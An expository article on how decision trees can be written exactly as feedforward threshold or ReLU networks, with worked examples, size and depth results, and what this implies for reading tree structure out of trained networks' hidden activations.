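# Decision trees encoded in feedforward networks, and what this means for reading trained networks

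## Decision trees, networks, and three senses in which a network can contain a tree

A decision tree is a classifier or regressor that applies yes/no tests to an input, one at a time, and returns the value stored at the end of the path. Statisticians and computer scientists have used decision trees for more than half a century, in large part because a person can follow a prediction from start to finish. A feedforward neural network makes predictions by passing numbers through layers of simple units, which a person can seldom follow in the same way. Yet anyone with a tree can write down a network that computes exactly the same function. *Neural Random Forests* (Biau, Scornet and Welbl, 2016) traces this idea to papers that Sethi and Brent published in 1990 and 1991. Trained networks pose a harder problem, because a network that behaves like a tree may or may not contain anything tree-like,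 and "contain" can mean several things.

### A small tree and the sum over its leaves

An internal node of a decision tree holds a test and has two children, one for each answer. A leaf is a node with no children, and it holds an output value. An input starts at the top node, the root, and moves to the child that matches each answer until it reaches a leaf. The depth of a node is the number of steps from the root to it, and the depth of the tree is the depth of its deepest leaf. Here, the size of a tree is its number of leaves, as in *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021). *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) counts every node instead, which gives about twice the size because a tree with L leaves has L − 1 internal nodes.

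Tests come in two common forms. An axis-aligned split compares one input coordinate with a threshold, as in x1 > 5. A tree of such splits cuts the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several coordinates with a threshold, as in 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 > 4, and its boundary can slant.

The following tree has three axis-aligned splits, four leaves and depth 3:

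```
x1 > 5 ?
├─ no  → leaf A: 10
└─ yes → x2 > 2 ?
         ├─ no  → leaf B: 20
         └─ yes → x1 > 8 ?
                  ├─ no  → leaf C: 30
                  └─ yes → leaf D: 40
```

The input x1 = 9, x2 = 1 passes the first test because 9 is above 5, so it goes on to the second. It fails the second because 1 is not above 2, so it stops at leaf B, and the output is 20. The input would also have passed the test x1 > 8, but that test is on a branch the input never enters. A program that runs the tree skips that test. A network usually computes all the tests for every input, so it needs some way to cancel the results of tests on branches the input doesn't enter.

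Logic supplies one. Let a, b and c stand for the answers to x1 > 5, x2 > 2 and x1 > 8, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A literal is one of these variables or its negation, that is, one answer to one test. A path indicator is a function equal to 1 when the input follows a given path from the root to a given node, and 0 otherwise; it is the AND of the literals on that path. The node that tests x1 > 8, for instance, has the path indicator "a and b". When the path ends at a leaf, its indicator is a leaf indicator. With answers coded as 0 and 1, AND is multiplication and negation is subtraction from 1, so the four leaf indicators are:

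```
leaf A: 1 − a
leaf B: a(1 − b)
leaf C: ab(1 − c)
leaf D: abc
```

The known ways of writing a tree into a network all rest on one identity:

```
tree output = sum over all leaves of (leaf value × leaf indicator)
```

Domke, in *Statistical Machine Learning Notes 12*, writes a decision tree on real-valued inputs as a sum of constants times region indicators, and *One Network Fits All?* (2021) writes each indicator as a product over the decisions on the path. The formula holds because exactly one leaf indicator is 1 for any input. The root's indicator is always 1, since every input starts there. An input that reaches an internal node goes to exactly one of its two children, so the node's indicator equals the sum of its children's indicators. We can repeatedly replace each internal node's indicator with that sum until only leaf indicators remain, so the leaf indicators add up to 1. Each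 is either 0 or 1, so exactly one is 1.

For the input (9, 1), the answers are a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. Leaf B's indicator is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and the other three are 0. The value of c doesn't affect the result, because c appears only in terms multiplied by b, which is 0. Multiplying out the whole sum for the example tree gives the shorter form 10 + 10a + 10ab + 10abc, so the output starts at 10 and increases by 10 for each level deeper the input goes.

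### Layers, threshold units and ReLUs

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

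One threshold unit can carry out one split. With weight 1 on x1, weight 0 on x2 and bias −5, it outputs 1 exactly when x1 > 5. An oblique split needs more than one non-zero weight. Another unit can compute an AND of two binary outputs a and b, since ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. These units can form a network with one hidden layer for the tests and a second for the leaves, or one with a hidden layer for each level of the tree.

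Every layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer, and the outputs of its units are hidden activations. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that these layers are called hidden because the training data specify what the output layer must produce, but not what the other layers should do. The learning algorithm determines what they do, and this need not correspond to the parts of a tree.

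### Three claims about one network

Someone who says that a network contains a tree may mean only that the two compute the same function. This claim is about outputs, so one could in principle test it without looking at the weights.

The statement may instead mean that the tree's path indicators are linearly readable from the hidden activations, so that each indicator equals, exactly or nearly, a weighted sum of those activations with weights of bounded size. In Boix-Adserà's precise version, an indicator g is readable if some weight vector w of length at most τ satisfies w·φ(x) = g(x) for every input x, where φ(x) is the vector of activations. Without the bound τ, g would count as readable even if it appeared only in the tenth decimal place of the activations, because the weights could multiply it by ten billion.

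The statement may also mean that individual neurons stand for the tree's nodes. Each internal node then has a neuron that carries its test or path indicator, and each leaf has a neuron that carries its leaf indicator. The paths in such a network are also linearly readable, because a node's path indicator is the sum of the indicators of the leaves below it. But a network with linearly readable paths need not compute the tree's function, since it could combine the path indicators into some other output.

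People reading a trained network often start with its outputs, and if those match a tree's, they may look inside the network for tests and branches. A linear probe (a linear model fitted to the activations) can find these only if the claim about readability holds, and inspecting single neurons can find them only if the claim about neurons holds. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### Same outputs, different insides

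Two small networks for the example tree show the gap. Both have a first hidden layer of three threshold units, which output a, b and c. Both have two units in the second hidden layer. In what can be called the binary-code network, these are threshold units u and v:

```
u = 1 if 2a − b + c − 1.5 > 0, else 0
v = 1 if a + b − 1.5 > 0, else 0
output = 10 + 10u + 20v
```

The counting network has two ReLUs there instead:

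```
g = ReLU(a)
h = ReLU(a + 2b + c − 2)
output = 10 + 10g + 10h
```

Only six combinations of answers can occur, because any x1 above 8 is also above 5.

| Leaf | a | b | c | u | v | g | h | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
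| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

In the binary-code network, every path indicator is linearly readable. Leaf A is 1 − a, leaf B is a − v, leaf C is a − u, and leaf D is u + v − a. But leaves B, C and D have no neurons of their own. The unit u is on for B and D but not for C, and every node that leads to both B and D also leads to C, so u matches no node. A network can therefore have linearly readable paths without having neurons that match nodes.

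The answer also depends on which activations one reads. Leaf B is not readable from u and v alone. For any weighted sum of u and v plus a constant, the values at A and D have the same sum as the values at B and C, but leaf B's indicator sums to 0 over A and D and to 1 over B and C. Boix-Adserà uses the activations of all internal neurons and notes that other definitions use only the last hidden layer.

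The counting network fails even when one reads every hidden unit, because no weighted sum of the activations plus a constant equals leaf C's indicator. The unit g only copies a, so it can be left out. The sum would have to be 0 in both rows for leaf A, which forces the constant and the weight on b to be 0. It would also have to be 0 in both rows for leaf B, which forces the weights on a and c to be 0. Only a multiple of h remains, and it can't be 1 when h = 1 and 0 when h = 2. The path indicator of the node that tests x1 > 8 fails too, because the multiple of h would have to be 1 in both cases.

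A cutoff at 1.5 would pick out leaf C, because a + b − c exceeds 1.5 only there. But a cutoff is an extra nonlinear step, in effect one more neuron that the network does not have.

Sometimes no probe can recover a decision tree's path from a network's hidden activations. *Deep Feedforward Networks* works through a network for XOR, the function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its hidden layer has two ReLUs, and the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the hidden activations (1, 0). Any decision tree for XOR has to test one of the bits at its root, and that test sends these two inputs down different branches. Since their hidden activations are identical, a probe of that layer cannot tell which branch an input took. The network's output is still correct because XOR is 1 for both inputs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026)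 makes the general point that functional similarity requires two models to preserve only the task output, so they can discard different irrelevant information.

These networks are all hand-made. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* compares a hand-made network with a trained one on the function "if x then y else z", where x, y and z are bits. As a tree, the function tests x at the root and then either y or z. The hand-made network has two hidden ReLUs, one for the leaf "x and y" and one for the leaf "not x, and z". The two leaves with value 0 need no neuron because they add nothing to the sum. Training a network of the same shape for 10,000 epochs reduced its worst-case error to 1%. One of the learned units roughly matches a leaf: its output is about 4 when x and y are both true and at most 0.4 otherwise. The other outputs 0 when x is false and z is true, and roughly 2.5, 2.7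 or 5.2 in the remaining cases.

In that trained network, not even the root's answer can be read exactly with a linear function. The leaf-like unit outputs 0 on three inputs where y is false. The other unit outputs 0 and 2.74 on the two of these where x is false, and 5.21 on the one where x is true. A linear function that is 0 on the first two inputs is also 0 on the third, so it cannot give 0 when x is false and 1 when x is true. This is a single run on a toy function, and the chapter notes that different runs can give quite different weights.

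Larger networks can also produce the same outputs through different hidden activations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others were trained on the finished image by ordinary gradient descent. The outputs matched, but the hidden neurons computed radically different patterns. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) deliberately altered a trained ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until together they looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label for any image in the training set. This proves that such a network can exist, but it doesn't show that training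 would ever find one.

Braun and colleagues also found that requiring robustness to random noise in the weights narrows the choice, at least in two-layer linear networks, which have no thresholds or ReLUs. Among the solutions that fit the training data equally well, the most robust ones all have the same hidden activations on that data, up to a rotation or reflection. Any feature that can be read linearly before a rotation can still be read afterward, with weights of the same overall size, but the rotation can spread a feature from one neuron across all of them.

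## Two hidden layers, one for the tests and one for the leaves

The binary-code and counting networks reproduce the example tree's outputs, but neither has a neuron for every leaf. A construction from around 1990 has a neuron for every test and every leaf, so the network contains the tree in all three senses. Sethi (1990), in *Entropy nets*, used it to design networks with far fewer connections than usual, in which the tree fixes the number of neurons in each layer. Brent (1991), in *Fast Training Algorithms for Multi-layer Neural Nets*, grew a decision tree from the data and converted it to a network, because back-propagation, the usual way of training a network, was slow and left the number of hidden units to guesswork. Brent already described the conversion as "by no means new".

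### The construction

The first hidden layer has one threshold unit for each internal node, and that unit performs the node's test. Brent allowed oblique splits as well as axis-aligned ones.

The second hidden layer has one threshold unit for each leaf. Its weight on a test is +1 if the path to the leaf requires a yes, −1 if it requires a no, and 0 if the test is not on the path. *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-Set Classification* (Hajnal, 2026) gives the bias as 0.5 minus the number of +1 weights. The output layer multiplies each leaf unit by the value stored at the leaf and adds up the results.

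For the example tree, let h1, h2 and h3 be the outputs of the three test units (the answers a, b and c from before):

```
h1 = 1 if x1 > 5, else 0
h2 = 1 if x2 > 2, else 0
h3 = 1 if x1 > 8, else 0

A = 1 if 0.5 − h1 > 0,            else 0
B = 1 if h1 − h2 − 0.5 > 0,       else 0
C = 1 if h1 + h2 − h3 − 1.5 > 0,  else 0
D = 1 if h1 + h2 + h3 − 2.5 > 0,  else 0

output = 10A + 20B + 30C + 40D
```

The bias works because of a simple count. Suppose the path to a leaf needs p yes answers. The weighted sum then equals p when every answer on the path matches, and each wrong answer lowers it by 1, whether it is a no in place of a yes or a yes in place of a no. With the bias 0.5 − p, the unit's total is

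```
total = 0.5 − (number of wrong answers on the path)
```

This is above zero only when there are no wrong answers. The input (9, 1) gives h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and h3 = 1, and the leaf units come out as follows:

| Leaf | Wrong answers on its path | Total | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | none | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | h2, h3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| D | h2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The network correctly outputs 20. The test x1 > 8 is true, but this doesn't change the output, because leaf B has weight 0 on h3, and h2 has the wrong value for C and D, which is enough to keep them off. In any tree, exactly one leaf unit fires, just as exactly one leaf indicator is 1.

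For classification, the output layer has one unit for each class. Each unit has weight 1 on every leaf of its class and a bias of −0.5, so it computes an OR over those leaves. According to Hajnal, Sethi called the three layers partitioning, ANDing and ORing. Hajnal worked out the same mapping independently before finding Sethi's paper.

Banerjee, in *Initializing Neural Networks using Decision Trees*, gives each literal its own unit, so "x1 > 5" and "x1 ≤ 5" are separate units and the connections that encode a path all have positive weights. Banerjee also deletes redundant literals before the conversion. For leaf D, "x1 > 5" is redundant because any x1 above 8 is also above 5. Leaf D therefore needs only the condition h2 + h3 − 1.5 > 0, which uses one fewer connection.

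### Answers coded as +1 and −1

Biau and colleagues code the two sides of a split as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Their leaf units have the same weights, but the bias depends only on the length ℓ of the path:

```
bias = −ℓ + 1/2
```

When all ℓ answers match, the weighted sum is ℓ and the total is 1/2. Each wrong answer now changes a term from +1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 2 instead of 1, so the total with m wrong answers is 1/2 − 2m. Biau and colleagues state that the total is at most −1/2 at every wrong leaf, which is correct, but the highest possible total there is −3/2.

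The leaf units also output +1 or −1, so the output layer has to correct for this. Each leaf's weight is half its value, and the output bias is half the sum of all the leaf values. In the example tree, the weights are 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the bias is 50. For the input (9, 1), only leaf B outputs +1, so the network outputs −5 + 10 − 15 − 20 + 50 = 20, which is B's value.

Biau and colleagues count an input exactly on a threshold as +1, whereas the example tree sends x1 = 5 down the "no" branch. With either convention, the network can match the tree exactly, as long as both use the same one. To make such networks trainable, Biau and colleagues replace the thresholds with smooth ramps, after which the network matches the tree only approximately.

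### How large the network is

For a tree with K leaves, the two-layer encoding needs K − 1 units in the first hidden layer and K in the second, or 2K − 1 in all. The example tree, with four leaves, needs 3 + 4 = 7 units.

The number of non-zero weights also depends on the tree's shape. An axis-aligned test needs one weight, and an oblique test can need one for every input coordinate. A leaf unit needs one weight for each test on its path, so the number of weights between the hidden layers is the sum of the leaf depths. In the example tree, this is 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9. Adding three weights for the tests and four for the leaf values gives 16 non-zero weights, plus seven biases.

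The encoding is sparse only if the tree is reasonably balanced. A complete tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, all at depth d, and needs d·2^d non-zero connections between the two hidden layers. A tree with K leaves that grows along a single branch, like the example, needs (K − 1)(K + 2)/2. For 1,024 leaves, the complete tree needs 10,240 connections and the single-branch tree 524,799, while connecting every test to every leaf would take 1,047,552.

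Hajnal's smallest single network for classifying all ten digits in MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, has 278 tests, 279 leaves and 10 outputs. It labels every training image correctly, which was Hajnal's only aim. The network has 298,871 parameters, counting the zeros. Of these, 217,952 are weights in the first layer, because the tests are oblique and each one has a weight for all 784 pixels. The path logic would be easy to follow, but each test would still be a weighted sum of 784 pixels.

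With only two classes, the network needs units for the leaves of just one class, since the output is the other class whenever none of them fires. Choosing the class with fewer leaves cuts the second layer by at least about half. Hajnal's smallest network for "is this digit a 0?" has 11 tests and 6 leaf units. A regression tree can save one leaf unit in a similar way. In the example, an output bias of 10 makes leaf A's unit unnecessary if the weights on B, C and D become 10, 20 and 30.

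The network needs more operations than the tree on an ordinary serial computer. Brent estimated that a network with t tests on n coordinates needs about n·t operations per input, while a balanced tree needs about n·log t because it carries out only the tests on one path. He therefore recommended running the tree itself on serial computers and using the network only on parallel hardware or as a starting point for further training.

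The same method works for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees. Biau and colleagues convert each tree separately, and the resulting networks sit side by side in one larger network. For M trees with K leaves each, this network has M(K − 1) test units and MK leaf units. One tree's test units are not connected to another tree's leaf units, and the output layer divides every leaf value by M. For any input, exactly one leaf unit per tree fires. Combinations of these units can define far more regions than there are leaf units. Biau and colleagues point out that the number of intersections between leaf regions can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

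### Why one hidden layer is not enough

If the inputs are already yes/no variables, a single hidden layer is enough, because the leaf units can connect directly to the inputs without a test layer.

For real-valued inputs, however, Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021) proved in *Neural Networks with Linear Threshold Activations* that no network with one hidden layer of threshold units can represent even the indicator of a square in the plane, the function that is 1 on the square and 0 elsewhere. The proof uses breakpoints, the points where the function is not constant in any surrounding disc, however small.

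If such a network existed, its output would be a weighted sum of half-plane indicators, one for each hidden unit, plus a constant. We can merge any units that have the same half-plane and drop any whose output weight is zero. Each remaining unit changes value along an entire straight line. Units with other boundary lines are constant near all but a few points of that line, so they cannot cancel the change. A unit for the opposite half-plane can't fully cancel it either, because both units output 0 on the line. The network's breakpoints therefore form infinite lines. But the breakpoints of the square's indicator are its four sides, which have finite length, so no such network exists.

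The same argument applies to the example tree. Its output changes along the whole line x1 = 5. It changes along x2 = 2 only where x1 is above 5, because leaf A covers everything to the left, and along x1 = 8 only where x2 is above 2. Because two of the three boundaries stop partway, no single layer of threshold units can represent the tree. Both come from tests below the root, which affect the output only for inputs that reach them.

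The obstacle doesn't arise with one input coordinate, because each boundary is a single point and can't stop partway. Khalife and colleagues show that one hidden layer can represent any piecewise constant function of one variable.

Two hidden layers are enough in any number of dimensions. The proof starts with a region bounded by flat sides, which is the set of points that satisfy m linear inequalities. The first layer has one unit for each inequality, which fires when the input violates it. A unit in the second layer counts the violations and fires when the count is below 1. The leaf units above count wrong answers in the same way.

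A piecewise constant function may take separate values on the edges and corners of its regions, so these need separate treatment. The indicator of a region's interior equals the indicator of the whole region minus that of its boundary. The boundary is a union of faces, so the inclusion–exclusion formula expresses its indicator as sums and differences of indicators of intersections of those faces. Each intersection is either empty or another face, which linear inequalities can describe. The second layer can therefore compute all these indicators at once, and the output layer adds them with the right signs.

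Khalife and colleagues also show that a function with p pieces needs at most p(p + 1)/2 + 1 hidden units if errors on the boundaries are acceptable. Their definition requires neighboring pieces to meet along whole shared edges, so the example tree's four regions become six pieces and the bound is 22 units. The two-layer encoding uses seven units and makes no errors on the boundaries. Much of the reduction comes from reusing each test near the root for every leaf below it.

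Brent's remark that one hidden layer "would suffice" is compatible with the theorem of Khalife and colleagues if "suffice" means approximation, because the theorem concerns exact equality at every point. Universal approximation theorems show that one hidden layer can come as close as one likes to a wide class of functions, but a close approximation can still be wrong in a thin strip along each boundary.

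Khalife and colleagues called their two-layer result surprising because researchers believed that ReLU networks need more layers as the number of inputs grows. That belief may be out of date. *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (2026) cites two October 2026 preprints, one by Zimmermann and one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar. According to the preprints' titles, two hidden layers suffice for ReLU networks too.

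### From the network back to the tree

Natarajan, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2020) proved a converse in *Programming by Rewards*, that every network obeying the construction's constraints computes a decision tree. They wanted to learn short if-then-else programs by gradient descent, so they needed a network they could turn back into a program.

Their version starts from a complete tree of depth d whose tests output +1 or −1. Each leaf unit is a ReLU with bias −d + ε, where ε is a small positive number. The unit for the correct leaf outputs ε, all the others output 0, and the output layer divides by ε. A leaf can hold a linear function of the input instead of a constant. A second set of units computes these functions, and the output layer multiplies each one by the output of the matching leaf unit.

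InferTree, the procedure for recovering the tree, copies the weights of each test unit to the corresponding internal node and the weights of each linear function to the corresponding leaf. It doesn't have to search for the tree's shape, because the constraints fix the weights between the hidden layers to the pattern of a complete tree. The lemma therefore applies only to networks designed as trees and gives no method for finding a tree in an arbitrary network.

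Weights of 0 and ±1 are not enough by themselves, even if exactly one unit in the second layer fires for every input. Take three tests on three different inputs, and these five units:

```
unit 1 fires if  h1 − h2 − 0.5 > 0
unit 2 fires if  h2 − h3 − 0.5 > 0
unit 3 fires if  h3 − h1 − 0.5 > 0
unit 4 fires if  h1 + h2 + h3 − 2.5 > 0
unit 5 fires if  0.5 − h1 − h2 − h3 > 0
```

Exactly one of the five units fires for each of the eight combinations of answers, and each has the weights and bias of a leaf unit. But they are not the leaves of any tree, because a tree's root test is on every path and so has a non-zero weight in every leaf unit. Here h1 has zero weight in unit 2, h2 in unit 3 and h3 in unit 1, so none of the three can be the root test. If the five units all have different output values, the smallest tree that computes the function has six leaves, because it has to split one of the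 five regions in two.

This suggests a way to check whether a pattern of weights comes from a tree, provided nobody has deleted redundant literals. The first step is to find a test with a non-zero weight in every leaf unit, which becomes the root. Its weights divide the leaf units into a +1 group and a −1 group, and the same step is repeated within each group until every group has one unit. In the example tree, only h1 has a non-zero weight in all four units. It separates A from the rest, h2 then separates B from C and D, and h3 separates C from D.

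### Choosing the leaf with the highest score

Threshold units are hard to train by gradient descent because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024) avoid thresholds in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*. Their network, DTSemNet, scores every leaf, and the leaf with the highest score determines the answer.

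A linear layer first computes each test's margin, the amount by which the input is above or below the threshold. Each margin then goes to two ReLUs, one that outputs its size if the answer is yes and one that does so if the answer is no. Each leaf's score is the sum of all the ReLU outputs except those for answers that would take an input off the path to that leaf. The weights in this sum are fixed at 0 or 1, so training changes only the tests.

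For the input (9, 1), the margins in the example tree are 9 − 5 = 4, 1 − 2 = −1 and 9 − 8 = 1. Their sizes add up to 6, and each leaf loses the margins of the tests that came out wrong for it:

| Leaf | Margins lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | none | 6 |
| C | 1 and 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 5 |

Leaf B has the highest score. The same steps prove that the correct leaf always scores highest. It loses nothing, so its score is the full total, while every other leaf has at least one wrong answer on its path and loses a positive amount. Ties can occur only when an input is exactly on a threshold, and Panda and colleagues exclude such inputs.

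DTSemNet and the two-layer encoding can compute the same classifier, but their activations hold different information. In DTSemNet, leaf B's unit outputs 6 for this input and would output a different number for another input in the same region. No weighted sum of the activations can equal a leaf indicator, because the activations change smoothly as an input crosses a threshold, while the indicator jumps. Someone who knows the design can still find an input's path through the tree from the signs of the margins.

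In Panda and colleagues' experiments, DTSemNet learned more accurate trees than the competing methods on every classification dataset and came first or second on the regression datasets. For regression, the network has to output the chosen leaf's value as well as choose the leaf, and training that step requires an approximate gradient.

### Running trees as matrix multiplications

Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast at multiplying matrices and comparatively slow at following branches. *A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving* (2020) presents Hummingbird, a program that converts trained trees into matrix operations. One of its three methods is the two-layer encoding in matrix form, with three multiplications and two comparisons. For the example tree, the matrix between the tests and the leaves is:

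| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| h2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Number of +1 entries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first multiplication picks out the coordinate that each test needs, and a comparison with the thresholds turns the results into answers. For (9, 1) these are (1, 0, 1). Multiplying them by the matrix gives −1, 1, 0 and 2 for the four leaves. Hummingbird then checks which of these numbers equals the one in the bottom row, where the two-layer encoding would use a bias and a threshold. Only leaf B matches, and the last multiplication turns the match into the output 20. (Hummingbird's own convention uses "less than" tests and gives +1 to the left branch, which changes the signs but not the method.)

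A batch of inputs can go through together, one in each row. For a forest, Hummingbird pads the smaller trees' matrices with zeros until all the trees have the same size, multiplies them in parallel and averages the results.

The matrix method does the extra work that Brent described. A tree of depth d needs d comparisons for one input, while the number of operations in the matrix method grows like 2^d. In the paper's experiments, the matrix method was the fastest of the three for trees up to depth 3 on ordinary processors and up to depth 10 on GPUs, and for small batches. For deeper trees, Hummingbird switches to methods that look up one node after another. Microsoft has built Hummingbird into a converter for LightGBM, a widely used library for tree models, so these models can run on GPUs as neural-network operations.

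### Uses in 2026

Recent work uses the mapping to put knowledge into a network before training. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets people write their own rules as a decision tree, converts the tree into an equivalent network, and trains the network to suggest improvements. The system then fits a new tree to the trained network's predictions and shows it to the user. In a study with 43 participants, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them.

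In *TreePIN²*, Wang, Sun and Chen (2026) start from a tree fitted to data and replace thresholds with smooth ramps so that every weight can change in training. They compared this starting point with five others on 12 prediction tasks. After 50 rounds of training, it had the best or joint-best average result on 10 of the tasks, but it was the worst of the six on a diabetes dataset. These results come from validation data, and they have not yet evaluated the test sets they put aside.

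Both systems have a pair of units for each test, one for yes and one for no. They build up each path one test at a time instead of putting all the leaves in a single second layer, so a deeper tree gives a deeper network.

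## One hidden layer for each level of the tree

With yes/no inputs, a single rule can build up the paths of any tree one test at a time.

Suppose a node has the path indicator p and tests the yes/no variable z. The path to its "yes" child adds the literal z, and the path to its "no" child adds the literal "not z". Two ReLUs compute the children's path indicators:

```
"yes" child = ReLU(p + z − 1)
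"no" child  = ReLU(p − z)
```

Since p and z are each 0 or 1, there are only four cases to check:

| p | z | p + z − 1 | "yes" child | p − z | "no" child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the input doesn't reach the node, both children's indicators are 0. If it does, the indicator for the child that matches the answer is 1 and the other is 0. The root's indicator is always 1, so its children's indicators are ReLU(z) and ReLU(1 − z). Each further layer uses the correct indicators at one depth to compute those at the next, so a tree of depth d needs d hidden layers.

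In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) use similar units to turn logical formulas into ReLU networks that match the formulas exactly on every yes/no input. Their AND of r inputs takes two units, ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r), where s is the number of inputs equal to 1. With yes/no inputs, s never exceeds r, so the second unit always outputs 0 and one unit is enough. They assign no logical meaning to inputs between 0 and 1, and they warn that further training can break the network's exact match with the formula.

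### Carrying values forward

In a plain feedforward network, each layer receives only the outputs of the layer before it. The network for the example tree doesn't use the answer b until the second layer or c until the third, so earlier layers have to pass them on. The first layer computes the value for leaf A, and the next two hidden layers have to pass it on to the output layer. A ReLU with weight 1 and bias 0 can copy each of these values, because ReLU(v) = v when v is 0 or 1.

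Let Nb and Nc be the path indicators of the nodes that test b and c. With the three test answers as inputs, the network is:

```
layer 1:  A = ReLU(1 − a)     Nb = ReLU(a)            copies of b and c
layer 2:  B = ReLU(Nb − b)    Nc = ReLU(Nb + b − 1)   copies of A and c
layer 3:  C = ReLU(Nc − c)    D  = ReLU(Nc + c − 1)   copies of A and B

output = 10A + 20B + 30C + 40D
```

The input (9, 1) has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, which gives:

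| Layer | New path indicators | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 0, Nb = 1 | b = 0, c = 1 |
| 2 | B = 1, Nc = 0 | A = 0, c = 1 |
| 3 | C = 0, D = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 |

The output is 20, as it should be. The answer c = 1 reaches the third layer but has no effect there, because Nc is 0.

Every layer in this network has four units, the same as the number of leaves in the tree. In general, if each internal node of a tree with L leaves has its own test, every layer has L units. Layer k contains the indicators of the nodes at depth k, copies of the leaves above that depth, and copies of the tests at depth k or below. If we cut the tree off at depth k, the first two groups correspond to the leaves of the shortened tree, which has one more leaf than internal nodes. The copied tests correspond to the full tree's remaining internal nodes. Since the full tree has L − 1 internal nodes, the layer has (L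 − 1) + 1 = L units, and the whole network has d·L.

We can avoid some of this copying. If several nodes test the same variable, they can share one copy. One unit can also hold all the finished leaves, as a running total of leaf value × leaf indicator, if we first add a constant to make the leaf values non-negative. But the running total makes the last layer harder to read. Once three leaves with different values share the total, no weighted sum of the last layer's activations equals the indicator of the leaf with the middle value. Leaf C was unreadable in the counting network for the same reason.

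Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2017), in *Deep neural network initialization with decision trees*, use this layout to choose a network's shape and starting weights before training. Their method, DJINN, keeps all the units of the previous layer and adds one for each internal node at the current level:

```
units in layer l = units in layer l − 1 + internal nodes at depth l
```

The count starts from the number of input coordinates, so the example tree, with two real-valued inputs, gets hidden layers of three and four units. DJINN has no hidden layer for the deepest level, which contains only leaves. The weights that carry inputs and finished leaves forward start at 1. The other weights along the tree's paths and the biases start at random values, and training has to find the thresholds. DJINN therefore starts with the tree's wiring but doesn't compute the tree's function, and Humbird and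 colleagues say they did not intend it to.

They wanted deeper networks partly because the two-layer encoding can get very wide for complicated trees. But under their rule, the last hidden layer has L − 2 more units than there are inputs, so for a large tree it is about as wide as the leaf layer it replaces.

### Computing only one child

An input that reaches a node but not its "yes" child must reach its "no" child. The "no" child's indicator is therefore p minus the "yes" child's, and it doesn't need a neuron. For the example tree, this leaves three ANDs:

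```
y1 = ReLU(a)
y2 = ReLU(y1 + b − 1)
y3 = ReLU(y2 + c − 1)

A = 1 − y1     B = y1 − y2     C = y2 − y3     D = y3

output = 10 + 10·y1 + 10·y2 + 10·y3
```

The output is 10 + 10a + 10ab + 10abc, the same formula as multiplying out the sum over leaves gave. For the input (9, 1), y1 is 1 and the other two are 0, so the output is again 20.

If a "no" child has its own test, the next layer can use the difference p − y directly, where p is the parent's indicator and y is the indicator of the parent's "yes" child. The unit for the "no" child's own "yes" child is then ReLU(p − y + z − 1), where z is now the "no" child's test.

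This version computes L − 1 ANDs instead of 2L − 2. In a plain feedforward network, most of that saving disappears because the subtraction needs a copy of the parent's indicator. Each layer has L − 1 units instead of L, so the example network shrinks from 12 units to 9.

### The same unit in Łukasiewicz logic

Łukasiewicz logic extends ordinary logic to all truth values from 0 to 1. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) gives its AND as max{0, x + y − 1} and its negation as 1 − x. The unit for the "yes" child is therefore the Łukasiewicz AND of p and z. The unit for the "no" child is the AND of p and "not z", because p + (1 − z) − 1 = p − z.

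This AND is associative, so nested ANDs merge into one:

```
ReLU(ReLU(a + b − 1) + c − 1) = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)
```

The equation holds for all values of a, b and c from 0 to 1. If a + b − 1 is positive or zero, the inner ReLU changes nothing. If a + b − 1 is negative, the left side is ReLU(c − 1), which is 0 because c is at most 1. The total on the right is less than c − 1, so the right side is also 0.

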